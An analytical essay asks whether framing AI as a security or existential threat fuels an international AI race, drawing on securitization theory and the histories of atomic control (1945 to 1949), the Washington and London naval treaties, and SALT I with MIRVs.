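# Does treating AI as a security threat fuel the race it is meant to prevent?

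## Securitization and the claim that warnings backfire

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. In recent years scientists, company heads and officials have warned that such systems could cause a catastrophe, perhaps even human extinction, and governments have held summits about the danger. One fear is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Some critics accept that the danger may be real but argue that warning governments about AI, or convening them to discuss it, speeds up the race that the warnings are meant to prevent. According to this backfire claim, a government that hears how powerful a technology is will want to have it first. Others argue that a danger both rivals fear makes restraint possible.

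Both views are about what happens when somebody presents an issue as a matter of survival. International relations scholars have a theory of this, and much of the AI debate uses its vocabulary.

### How an issue becomes a security issue

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitization in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the central book of the Copenhagen School. They use the term to mean presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures outside normal politics. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that a securitizing actor, usually someone with authority such as a minister, declares a threat to the existence of a referent object, which is the thing to be protected (a state, an economy or a species, for example). The audience may be the public or other members of the elite. If it accepts the claim,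 the actor gains license for extraordinary measures such as special powers or the use of force. Until the audience accepts it, the declaration is only a "securitizing move".

The size of the harm does not determine which issues are treated as security threats. Gideon Futerman illustrates this in *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024) with a hypothetical coal plant that country A builds near its border. The plant's smoke kills ten of country B's citizens a year, yet nobody expects B to bomb it. If A fired a missile that killed five, B might seriously consider bombing the launch site.

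Calling a problem a security issue also shapes how it is handled. Wæver's *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) argued that the term "security" developed in dealings between states, so using it makes people think in terms of threat and defense and hands the problem to the state. Its logic comes from war: challenge, resistance, escalation, then victory or defeat. It also presumes an opponent with a will of its own, which is one reason Wæver doubted that "environmental security" was a good idea, since hardly anyone pollutes to subdue a neighbor. AI fits the term badly for a similar reason. No government plans to lose control of its own system, whereas a rival state is the kind of opponent security policy is designed to handle. Wæver preferred desecuritization, which means moving an issue out of emergency treatment and back into ordinary politics.

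It is hard to say when a securitizing move has succeeded. Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures*, found several answers within a few pages of the 1998 book. In one passage, the actor only has to argue that there is a threat, and no emergency measure has to follow. In another, securitization consists of an existential threat, emergency action and a break with the rules. In a third, the audience decides whether the move succeeds. Mark Salter, whose work Floyd reviews, looks for new or emergency powers. Floyd drops the audience and sets three conditions: an actor identifies a threat that justifies a response, that actor or someone under its instructions then changes behavior, and the actor justifies the change by pointing to the same threat.

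Dropping the audience may go too far, but it is certainly fair to ask which audience counts. Thierry Balzacq, Sarah Léonard and Jan Ruzicka recall in their review, *‘Securitization’ revisited*, that Tony Blair took Britain into Iraq in 2003 without public support but with Parliament's formal agreement. They suggest looking for the "enabling audience", the one that empowers somebody to act. For AI that means presidents, party leaders and legislatures more than newspaper readers.

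Suppose scientists warn that AI could kill everyone, and a government then spends heavily on AI, citing the threat from China. By Floyd's last condition, the scientists' securitizing move failed, because nobody acted for the reason they gave. A separate move, which presented China as the threat, succeeded. The backfire claim is that the scientists' warning helped the second move succeed.

### Humanity against the nation

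Buzan and Wæver's *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009) extended the theory to macrosecuritization, in which the thing to be protected is larger than a state. It can be a civilization or, in the AI debate, all of humanity. National securitization seeks to protect the nation, usually from a named rival. The Copenhagen School had mostly studied states and similar groups, which readily cast one another as threats, while anyone who speaks for the whole world has trouble finding an audience.

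The Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears, who died in 2023 soon after finishing a doctorate, asked why states so often fail to act on threats to everyone. In a dissertation abstract included in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, Sears argues that the answer lies mainly in whether the great powers reach consensus or remain rivals. No world body has the authority to act for humanity's security, so the great powers decide, and two stories compete for their attention, one about humanity and one about the nation. When the national story prevails, Sears writes, "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat." Which story prevails depends on how stable the distribution of power is, on the strength and interests of the domestic groups promoting each story, and on what leaders believe about the threats.

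Sears surveyed ten cases and studied three closely: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control, the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI since 2014. According to Futerman, Sears counted the ozone hole, nuclear winter, nuclear non-proliferation, and biological weapons as at least partial successes.

The coding of these cases is debatable. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who knew Sears, asked in *Nathan Sears* (2023) whether the Biological Weapons Convention can count as a success when the Soviet Union cheated on it and launched the largest biological weapons program ever. He also thought the limits on anti-ballistic missiles were an excellent example of great-power consensus. Because there are only ten cases, reclassifying one or two matters a good deal.

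Other explanations for the failures focus on time. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, find the existing accounts of why nuclear weapons and climate change resisted macrosecuritization unconvincing. They point out that speaking of a threat to humanity's existence implies that humanity's time could run out. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears but stresses timing. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, by the same author, explains that there was no consensus about the danger of nuclear weapons when scientists invented them, and by the time the danger was plain, institutions had formed around the bomb that made it hard to give up. This account implies that early warnings are very useful, which is nearly the opposite of the claim that warnings backfire.

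Sears's theory explains why warnings about threats to humanity lose out to warnings about threats to the nation when great powers are rivals. It does not show that warnings about humanity backfire, though people sometimes use it to argue this, because a warning can lose out without making anything worse.

### The four links of the backfire claim

To get from "the warning lost" to "the warning sped up the race", four things have to happen.

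**Officials may hear the warning as proof of the technology's power.** A warning that a machine could end civilization also implies that the machine is extraordinarily powerful, and that may be what a defense ministry remembers. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of AI policy in the US, the EU and China, treats talk of existential risk as a securitizing move that mobilizes political attention, institutional authority and regulatory resources. This gives some reason to think warnings mobilize governments, but mobilizing regulatory resources is different from racing to build AI. For warnings to fuel a race, officials would have to respond to the technology's power rather than its danger.

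**The thing to be protected shifts from humanity to the nation.** The usual example is *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Futerman counted 31 mentions of "national security" in it and six of "humanity". In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) coded 25 American texts. They found that scientific and technical organizations mostly presented AI as a threat to all humanity, while government documents were split between naming adversaries and describing risks to manage (an approach that scholars call riskification). This is good evidence that the framings coexist, but it can't show that one turns into the other, as this step of the argument requires.

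**The state responds with money, secrecy and controls.** In the scheme that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapt, threat language justifies secrecy and unconstrained action, while risk language justifies precautions and safety margins. Some proposals fit the threat language. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes one for the US government to create "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

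**The rival reads this as hostile and responds in kind.** This is the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to be safer make another less safe, because the other cannot tell whether the steps are defensive. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes an extreme case in which the state that is behind in a race to superintelligence may feel justified in attacking, since it could see the leader's deployment as a threat to its existence. Scholars have long disagreed about whether rivals frighten each other into escalation (the spiral model) or whether strength holds back a rival with expansionist aims (the deterrence model).

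This last link doesn't depend on warnings about AI, since a country that builds it for profit or prestige can also alarm its neighbors. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a model by Stafford and colleagues that combines the security dilemma with features of patent races, such as uncertainty and the advantage of moving first. It also describes a study by Barnhart of how prestige drove the US–Soviet space race. These factors are enough to cause a race without any warnings of extinction. Futerman, however, thinks words alone can be enough. He argues that once officials see AGI supremacy as essential to the state's survival, a race will be on "even if there is no real competitor."

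Futerman objects to the national framing, though. He thinks macrosecuritization, if it succeeded, would probably be safer in the long run than ordinary politics.

### Shared fear as a reason for restraint

The opposing causal chain starts from the same warning. Leaders on both sides come to believe that an uncontrolled system would harm them no matter who built it. Winning the race then looks less attractive, and agreeing to restraint looks more attractive. Each side also has some reason to trust the other's promise of restraint, because it knows the other is frightened too. This is why *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that policy makers must recognize loss of control as a risk of racing, and why *The Manhattan Trap* calls a race to superintelligence self-defeating.

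Suppose a state that races expects to win with probability *p*, that winning is worth *V* and losing is worth zero, and that any race ends in loss of control with probability *r*, doing harm *L* to everyone. Racing is then worth (1 − *r*)*pV* − *rL*, compared with *R* for agreed restraint. A warning can raise a government's estimate of *r*, which makes racing look worse, but it can also raise the estimate of *V*, which makes racing look better. The backfire claim depends on the second effect being larger.

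The same sum shows a weakness in the opposing chain. If the rival will race regardless, a state that stops alone gives up *pV* and removes only part of *r*. Fear therefore raises the value of mutual restraint but does little to raise the value of unilateral restraint, so the chain works only if each side can check on the other.

Wæver's essay contains an example of the mechanism working. During German unification, he wrote, a "mutual fear of losing control of the process led to mutual self-control", and each major power took account of the others' concerns. But the conditions were favorable, because the process was short and open, and the powers could see what the others were doing. One cannot assume any of these conditions for AI laboratories.

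A rival may also distrust the word "humanity". Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, warn that security measures in humanity's name could serve "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". A Chinese official who hears an American proposal to limit AI for everyone's sake might reasonably wonder whether this was happening, particularly if the limits would preserve an American lead. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, offers a partial way out by arguing that a state that ignores threats to humanity also undermines its own survival, the core of national security. On this view, the opposing chain can run through national interest.

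### Words, capabilities and the evidence that would decide

The main objection to this argument is that words don't drive arms races. Realists in international relations hold that some things are threatening whatever anybody says about them. On this view, a state watches its rival's chips, data centers and weapons, and it would compete for a technology this useful even if every scientist kept quiet. Scott Watson, a political scientist sympathetic to securitization theory, concedes that the theory gives analysts no way to tell real threats from constructed ones. A reader replying to Watson's post asked for evidence that different ways of constructing a threat lead to different outcomes, such as war or no war. The reader thought such evidence would be an important step toward persuading people to care about "how we talk about tanks, as opposed to just counting tanks."

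Constructivists, who hold that threats get their meaning from shared understandings, reply that capabilities alone don't determine what counts as a threat. North Korea's nuclear arsenal alarms Washington, while Britain's much larger one, which could devastate the United States, does not. *‘Securitization’ revisited* gives a stronger example, in which George W. Bush persuaded a majority of Americans that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction ready for use, although Iraq had no such stockpile.

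The reply shows that talk can matter, but not that talk about AI has mattered. Many securitization scholars avoid claims of the form "if A, then B," but the claim that warnings backfire has that form. It means that the race would have been slower without the warnings, and supporting that requires evidence about causes.

The best evidence is the timing of events. If the rival had a goal, a budget and a program before the warning, the warning did not cause it to start racing. The warning may still have sped the rival up, but then its pace should have increased afterward by more than progress in the technology would explain. This is hard to show, because people issue warnings when a technology is advancing fast, which is also when governments spend money on it.

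Records of why officials acted would also help. If warnings backfire, officials should cite the warning, or the power it described, when they approve programs to build the technology, and the rival's officials should then cite those programs. If officials on both sides instead cite markets, prestige or each other's existing weapons, the warning probably didn't drive the programs. Evidence that warnings lead to restraint would be limits that both sides accepted after taking the danger seriously, that required each to give up something it wanted, and that both then kept. Compliance matters because the Soviet Union secretly continued its biological weapons program after joining the 1972 convention that banned such weapons.

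Talk of an AI race predates the warnings and summits of 2023, which counts against the simplest version of the backfire claim, that those events set off the race. In 2018, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, by Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, already described race rhetoric as increasingly common and pointed to China's announced ambition for global leadership. But some warnings came before that ambition, since Sears dated the effort to present AI as a threat to humanity from 2014. To blame those earlier warnings for China's ambition, one would want evidence that its planners had read them.

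## The atomic bomb and the failure of international control, 1945 to 1949

The history of the atomic bomb contains some evidence for both sides. In 1939 physicists warned the American government that such a bomb might be possible, and the government later built one. In 1946 the government, alarmed by what it had made, proposed handing atomic weapons over to an international authority, but on conditions the Soviet Union would not accept.

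### The Einstein–Szilard letter

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt that another émigré physicist, Leo Szilard, had largely drafted. It said that a chain reaction in uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Roosevelt received the letter in October and set up a small advisory committee.

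A warning about the bomb thus helped start the program that built it. This closely resembles the backfire claim, except that Szilard and Einstein were not asking for restraint. They wanted the government to speed up the physicists' experiments and secure a supply of ore, because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In securitization terms, they described a threat to one nation from a rival, so officials were not misreading a warning about humanity. Szilard and Einstein were wrong about Germany, whose program did not get far, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, and Einstein later said that he would have done nothing had he known this.

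The letter probably contributed only a little to the Manhattan Project. The committee's first budget for experiments was $6,000. In 1941 British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible and sent their reports to Washington, where, according to the physicist Mark Oliphant, the committee's chairman locked them in his safe without showing them to the members. Zaidi and Dafoe credit Britain with the first concerted bomb program and date the start of the Manhattan Project to October 1941, two years after the letter arrived and shortly after the British findings had reached more energetic officials. The British work grew out of calculations that two refugee physicists in Birmingham made independently of the letter. The letter may have brought the American bomb forward by some months, but the program would very likely have existed anyway. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites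 a 2015 study in which Grace similarly concluded that Szilard's warnings and campaigning as a whole had limited or ambiguous success.

### How the warnings became American policy

Warnings about an arms race came later than warnings about a German bomb. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the project and open negotiations. Bohr thought he had impressed Roosevelt, who mainly came away thinking that Bohr might be a security risk. In September, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime science, advised that other countries could catch up within four years (the Soviet Union took five) and that too much secrecy could bring on an arms race with the Soviets.

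After Hiroshima such views spread quickly. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada jointly declared that the bomb was an unprecedented means of destruction, that there was no adequate military defense against it, and that no country could keep a monopoly on it. In December Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly set up the following month. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that nobody made comparably radical proposals for any other weapon in the 1940s. They attribute the radical proposals for the bomb to fear of it, combined with a feeling, after a terrible war, that ordinary politics had failed.

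### What the Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed

In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study what controls on atomic energy the United States should seek. The committee gave the job to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power agency. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, was their physicist. After seven weeks of nearly full-time work, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) published *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*. They hoped to stop an "already launched" arms race before it gathered too much momentum.

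The consultants thought inspection alone would fail. If countries could mine uranium and make bomb-grade material for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to guess at each government's intentions, and intentions can change. So the document, usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would do the dangerous work itself. The Authority would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, so that no country could lawfully compete for them. It would run the refineries and the plants that made nuclear fuel, and do the research on explosives. Countries could keep their own power stations under license, using "denatured" fuel that supposedly could not go into a bomb. (Physicists believed at the time that this was possible. It isn't.)

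The consultants planned to spread the plants among countries in a strategic balance, in case a government seized those on its soil. If the system collapsed, each side would have some facilities and none would begin the new race far behind.

Acheson's committee, which included General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, added a letter describing the order in which the United States would share its knowledge. Delegates would first learn enough to judge whether the plan could work. The committee estimated that this knowledge might save a well-equipped country as much as a year on a five-year bomb program, though it seriously doubted that any country other than Britain or Canada could build a bomb that fast. Most of the remaining science would follow once the Authority existed. The United States would share industrial know-how when the Authority was ready to run plants, and the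 design of the bomb last. The Authority would also take physical control in stages, first of mines, then of factories, and finally of explosives.

The letter left open when the United States would stop making bombs. It would have to stop eventually, but neither the opening of talks nor the founding of the Authority would require it to. The Soviet Union would therefore have had to let foreigners into its mines while the Americans went on building bombs, and *Pravda* later attacked the official American plan on this point.

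### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

President Harry Truman picked the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report and rewrote parts of it. On June 14, 1946, he told the UN commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead", a line that Lewis-Jones uses as an epigraph. This was a clear appeal to the survival of humanity, but his changes to the plan mostly protected the United States.

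The consultants had said nothing about enforcement or the Security Council veto, an omission that *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb's development, describes as intentional. They relied on openness to let everyone see a violation early. Baruch demanded swift and certain punishment for violations, possibly including atomic attack, and wanted to end the great powers' right to veto it. His plan also returned mining and refining to private industry. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the United States would guarantee to eliminate its stockpile only once the Authority could ensure that no other state could build a bomb.

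Baruch's plan also began with a survey of Soviet raw materials, and the United States would not have to make matching disclosures at that stage. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because Washington could learn where the Soviet uranium was and then withdraw with little to lose. Truman's secretary of commerce, Henry Wallace, made the same complaint in 1946. He said the Soviets held only two cards, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their ores, and that under the plan they would have to show both before the United States decided whether to continue.

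Most of the public quarrel was about the veto, which probably mattered much less. As Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out, the UN's voting rules would not decide whether a great power that broke the treaty faced war. But Baruch had told the American public that the issue was vital, which left him little room to give way.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on June 19 with a plan that reversed the order. States would ban atomic weapons first and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. In July, according to the N.Z. Press Association report *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko denied that the Soviets wanted to leave punishment to national governments alone and said the Security Council could also impose sanctions. He also said the Americans greatly exaggerated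 the importance of inspection. Since only the United States had bombs to destroy, it could not accept this plan either, and historians doubt that the Soviets expected it to.

The Soviet position on inspection did soften. The historian David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, draws on Stalin's cables from that autumn. In October a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet delegation appeared to oppose verification altogether. In November Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov suggested calling for permanent international inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin agreed two days later. By December Gromyko accepted that inspectors could make day-to-day decisions by majority vote.

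On December 30, 1946, the commission voted 10 to 0 for a report built on Baruch's proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The same day, Gromyko asked to reconsider the American proposals item by item and to go ahead with a ban without delay, so the American and Soviet governments still disagreed about who would give up what, and when. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946), in the *New York Herald Tribune*, understated this disagreement when it reported that the veto over punishment was the only major point still in dispute.

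The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history, calls the plan "a dead letter by early 1947", but talks continued. In 1948 most of the commission supported an American proposal to suspend its work. A Ukrainian delegate protested in the UN Security Council that this would wreck the General Assembly's resolutions against atomic weapons. That November Moscow told its diplomats that quotas on atomic production were useless without a ban. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. By then the number of atomic bombs in the world had grown from under 20 in 1947 to more than 100.

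### Was it the framing, the timing or Stalin?

*Nathan Sears* reports that Sears counted international control of atomic energy among the failures of macrosecuritization. In his account, the great powers stopped seeing the bomb as a threat to humanity and came to see it as a matter of national security. *Against Aschenbrenner* adds that Sears thought states often made the danger worse when they acted on it as a national security threat.

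The American record fits this quite well. In September 1945 Secretary of War Henry Stimson proposed that the West share peaceful atomic technology and promise not to use its bombs if the Soviets agreed not to build one. In February and March 1946, news broke of a Soviet spy ring, the diplomat George Kennan sent his "Long Telegram" from Moscow arguing against cooperation, and Soviet troops stayed in Iran past their deadline for leaving. By mid-1946 the administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda. In 1947 even Oppenheimer urged the American delegate to withdraw from the talks.

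The timing does not show that the framing caused international control to fail. Soviet spying and the Soviet troops in Iran were real grounds for distrust. "Displaced" also implies that both governments once put the security of humanity first, and nothing in the Soviet record suggests that Moscow ever did.

In *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (*European Journal of International Relations*, 2026), Matthew Rendall puts more weight on timing. When the bomb was new, leading scientists and many politicians wanted international control or even world government, but Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. This led to what scholars call the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control while its effects are still unclear, but by the time they are clear, too much depends on it.

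Rendall adds a reason why the arrangement has lasted. Nuclear weapons appear to make major wars rarer but would make the next one much worse. In any single year, that trade can look worthwhile. The people alive now and their leaders get most of the benefit, while later generations and other countries carry most of the risk, and each new generation faces the same temptation. Surveys have found that many Americans and Russians thought they had a sizable chance of dying in a nuclear war, yet few listed it among their country's main problems, partly because it seemed far off and they saw nothing they could do about it.

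The three governments that signed the November 1945 declaration agreed that the bomb was terrible but had not settled whether to give it up. The US Army expected atomic weapons to play a useful but not decisive part in slowing a Soviet advance, while the air force came to see them as a means of winning outright. Groves usually said the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb. His estimate rested partly on a secret effort to corner the world's uranium, so outsiders could not check it. An official who expects to stay ahead for decades and sees little danger in the race itself has little reason to accept limits. Uchaev and Kvartalnov find a similar attitude in the debates of the 1940s, when policymakers were inclined to treat the bomb as something humanity could live with indefinitely.

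There is good evidence of lock-in by the end of the decade. In 1949 American admirals told Congress that the air force's plan for an "atomic blitz" was immoral and would not win a war. They then proposed that navy carrier bombers deliver tactical atomic strikes instead. By then the services were fighting over the atomic mission and its funding. But lock-in cannot explain the failure of international control in 1946, when the arsenal was tiny and the habits around it were new. For that year Rendall has to rely on the lack of agreement.

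A simpler, rival explanation is that Stalin was never going to stop the crash program he had ordered in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Forty years later, Gromyko had no doubt about this. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians broadly agree. Stalin did not seem to fear the bomb or an arms race and would not tolerate foreign inspectors. The movement on inspection in November 1946 does little to undermine this explanation. According to the Wilson Center's account, Stalin wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly. He needed a reasonable-sounding counter-proposal to do that, whether or not he wanted a deal.

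This is the strongest of the three accounts of why the talks failed, and it means better wording in Washington would almost certainly not have saved them. It weakens the other two accounts less than it seems to. Stalin's indifference to the danger is much of what Rendall means by a lack of agreement. Gromyko also added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons." If Gromyko was right, Stalin refused partly because he expected the Americans to keep their weapons, and American conduct gave him no reason to think otherwise.

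Each side also had good grounds for fear. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have given it a list of Soviet targets, and American generals such as Curtis LeMay favored attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. They can imagine success only under drastic conditions, such as Stalin dying in the fall of 1945 or the two powers starting with equal arsenals. They also warn that historians know far less about Soviet decisions than American ones, so claims about what Stalin would never have done call for some caution.

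### How far the record supports the backfire claim

This history best supports the step in the backfire claim where a rival sees a state's measures as hostile and responds in kind. The bombing of Hiroshima led the Soviet Union to speed up its program and Britain to restart its own. Molotov called the Baruch Plan a device for keeping the American monopoly, and a Soviet physicist advising the delegation expected any international authority to be American in practice. But Stalin was responding to a working weapon that the United States had just used on two cities, which was enough to alarm him without anything Bohr or the UN did.

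In early 1946, officials in Washington shifted their concern from humanity to the nation, though Soviet behavior explains this better than the scientists' warnings do. The warnings also can't explain the spending on the bomb, because the United States had spent nearly $2 billion on it before the public campaign for international control began. A warning may sometimes alert officials to a technology's power, but after Hiroshima they already knew how powerful the bomb was. The 1939 letter to Roosevelt is a better example of a warning that alerted officials to a weapon's power, though it was written for that purpose.

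Both programs continued unhindered during the negotiations, and there is no sign that the talks sped up either one. The Soviet program did benefit from an American publication, the Smyth Report, but this was an official account of how the United States had built the bomb, not a warning or a product of diplomacy. Groves backed its release in August 1945, partly to justify what the project had cost, and the Soviet secret police had 30,000 copies of a translation printed.

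The episode partly supports the opposing view. Fear of the bomb helped persuade the United States, the only country that had it, to consider giving it up, which is more than most realists would predict. But the fear was weaker among the decision-makers, and it did not produce terms that both sides could trust. Agreements on nuclear weapons came only after both superpowers had become vulnerable to nuclear attack.

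### What carries over to AI

Zaidi and Dafoe studied these years to learn how governments might control AI. They conclude that radical proposals can become official policy when a technology is spectacular enough and ordinary politics seems to have failed. Such proposals need the support of officials who care mainly about national power, but that support is fickle, as Baruch's was. Excluding skeptics can backfire, as it did when Byrnes kept influential senators out of his atomic diplomacy in 1945 and they undermined it. They also suggest looking for officials who are about to leave office. Stimson made his case for international control to the cabinet just before retiring, when he had little to lose and could still add to his legacy.

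*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites Boudreaux and colleagues' conclusion that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. The United States would repeat Baruch's mistake almost exactly if it asked China to open its data centers first while American companies went on training larger models.

The comparison between the atomic bomb and AI has limits. GovAI's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* recommends treating the bomb's history as a traveler's account of a nearby land rather than a map. Zaidi and Dafoe put more trust in how people reasoned at each step than in the final result, because this is a single case and one shock could have changed its outcome.

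Several of the differences they list between AI and nuclear weapons make AI harder to control. Private companies develop most of it, it already has great commercial value, and the barriers to entry are lower. Training runs are harder to detect from abroad than nuclear tests. AI also has no obvious point at which a government could decide it had enough, whereas the value of more warheads levels off once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack.

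AI also has no counterpart to Hiroshima, which showed everyone in 1945 what the bomb did. People who worry about losing control of AI have to rely on arguments and experiments. Governments therefore depend much more on warnings for information, and a misunderstood warning could do more harm than it could in 1946. This makes the history of the bomb weak evidence on the part of the backfire claim that matters most for AI, which is how officials react when they learn of a technology's power mainly from people who fear it.

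The atomic bomb and AI also endanger different people. An American bomb threatened America's enemies, and the United States had little to fear from its own arsenal until another country had one too. Loss of control of an AI system would threaten its makers as well, which gives even the leader in a race a reason to hold back that neither Truman nor Stalin had in 1946.

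## Naval and missile treaties that moved the competition elsewhere

In 1922 and 1972, rival powers agreed to limit some of their most important weapons, first battleships and then long-range nuclear missiles, and they mostly kept their word. But they went on competing with weapons the treaties did not cover. So even if shared fear leads governments to agree on limits in good faith, the race may not slow very much.

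### The Washington Naval Treaty and the cruisers

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building or planning new battleships. In November 1921, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the three countries scrap much of their fleets and build no battleships for ten years. The treaty, which France and Italy also signed, kept close to this plan. As printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), it capped each navy's total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) at 525,000 tons for the United States and for the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy.

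Fear of catastrophe had little to do with the treaty. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, attributes the agreement to war-weariness, pressure to cut spending, and the domestic troubles of President Warren Harding and Prime Minister David Lloyd George. The treaty is therefore weak evidence on whether fear leads rivals to negotiate, but good evidence of what happens after they sign.

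The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it did not limit how many of these ships, which were smaller and cheaper than battleships, a navy could have. Leaving their number unlimited made the treaty easier to sign. The British admiral David Beatty had argued that the empire's trade routes required a certain number of cruisers, however many other countries had, and France took a similar view. The navies also had plenty of small ships left over from the war, so nobody was racing to build more.

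Britain laid down no cruisers between the Armistice of 1918 and the treaty. By April 1925 it had laid down five, according to Hansard (1925), the record of British parliamentary debates. The British Empire had 11 under construction in February 1927 (Hansard, 1927), and by November 1928 it had finished seven 10,000-ton cruisers and was building six more. The United States had started ten lighter cruisers just after the war and then no more until 1926. By late 1928 it was building eight 10,000-ton ships, and the Senate was considering a bill for fifteen others. Japan had six under construction at the end of 1926 and four more planned. Hall says the treaty's limits almost entirely determined the design of these ships. Naval architects wanted the most powerful vessel that would not count as a capital ship, and people called the result a "Washington" cruiser.

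This was less of a race than it sounds. Hansard (1928) also gives totals for cruisers of all kinds, which had fallen since 1914 from 112 to 51 in the British fleet and from 35 to 32 in the American one. Many of the new ships were replacements, though much stronger ones. Britain had designed cruisers of nearly 10,000 tons during the war, so the type predated the treaty. In a February 1927 message to Congress, printed in the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in France (Herrick)*, President Calvin Coolidge said that rivalry "stifled" in battleships would sooner or later appear in the classes without limits, though he did not think it had begun yet. A conference at Geneva that summer failed to agree on cruisers, and the American bill of 1928 made his optimism harder to share.

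Some of the effort went into aircraft carriers. The treaty capped their total tonnage, but according to a US Navy history, most of that allowance was unused, while most of the battleship allowance was already used. Each country could also convert two unwanted capital ships into carriers. These terms encouraged work on the kind of ship that came to dominate the next naval war.

### The repair of 1930

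In London in 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan finally capped the total tonnage of their cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Hoover's *Statement About the London Naval Conference* (1930) gave the British cruiser limit as 339,000 tons and the American one as 323,000, or 339,000 if the United States built the same mix of ships as Britain. A wire report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, listed the effects on cruisers with 8-inch guns. Britain would drop three planned ships, the United States would complete no more than 15 of its planned 23 before 1936, and Japan would stay at 12.

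The London treaty then moved the competition again, on a smaller scale. It set separate limits for cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches and for those with guns of 6.1 inches or less. Japan designed the *Mogami* class, which carried fifteen 6.1-inch guns, and the United States responded with ships carrying fifteen 6-inch guns. After the treaties lapsed, Japan refitted the *Mogami* class with 8-inch guns.

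### SALT I and multiple warheads

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union began in November 1969. In May 1972 they produced a five-year agreement on offensive missiles, which the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) describes as essentially a holding action. Under the *Interim Agreement* (1972), neither country could start building more fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles. The United States could have at most 710 launchers on submarines and the Soviet Union 950. Both could modernize their missiles and put any number of warheads on each one.

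By then the United States had a way to put several warheads on one missile and send each to a different target, using multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRVs. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Origin of MIRV* traces the idea to 1960–1964. The National Security Archive's *Multiple Independently Targetable Reentry Vehicles (MIRVs)* reports that officials decided in 1966 to enlarge the Minuteman missile, which made it powerful enough to carry them. The air force first flew the new version, Minuteman III, on August 16, 1968, more than a year before the talks opened. The United States deployed it in 1970 and a submarine missile with MIRVs, Poseidon, in 1971. The Soviet Union deployed MIRVs on land in 1975 and at sea in 1978.

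The number of American launchers had not changed since 1967. The Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* counts 1,054 on land and 656 on submarines that year. According to WorldDisk, a copy of Wikipedia, the United States replaced about 550 older Minutemen with three-warhead missiles between 1970 and 1975. The navy put Poseidon missiles on 31 of its 41 missile submarines, and the hobbyist history Naval Gazing's *NWAS Poseidon* estimates about 160 warheads per submarine. These rough figures imply that about 1,050 launchers, which could once have attacked one target each, could now attack about 6,600 separate targets in total. By the Defense Department's counts, American strategic warheads rose from about 5,700 in 1972 to 9,200 at the start of 1979, and Soviet warheads rose from about 2,500 to 5,000.

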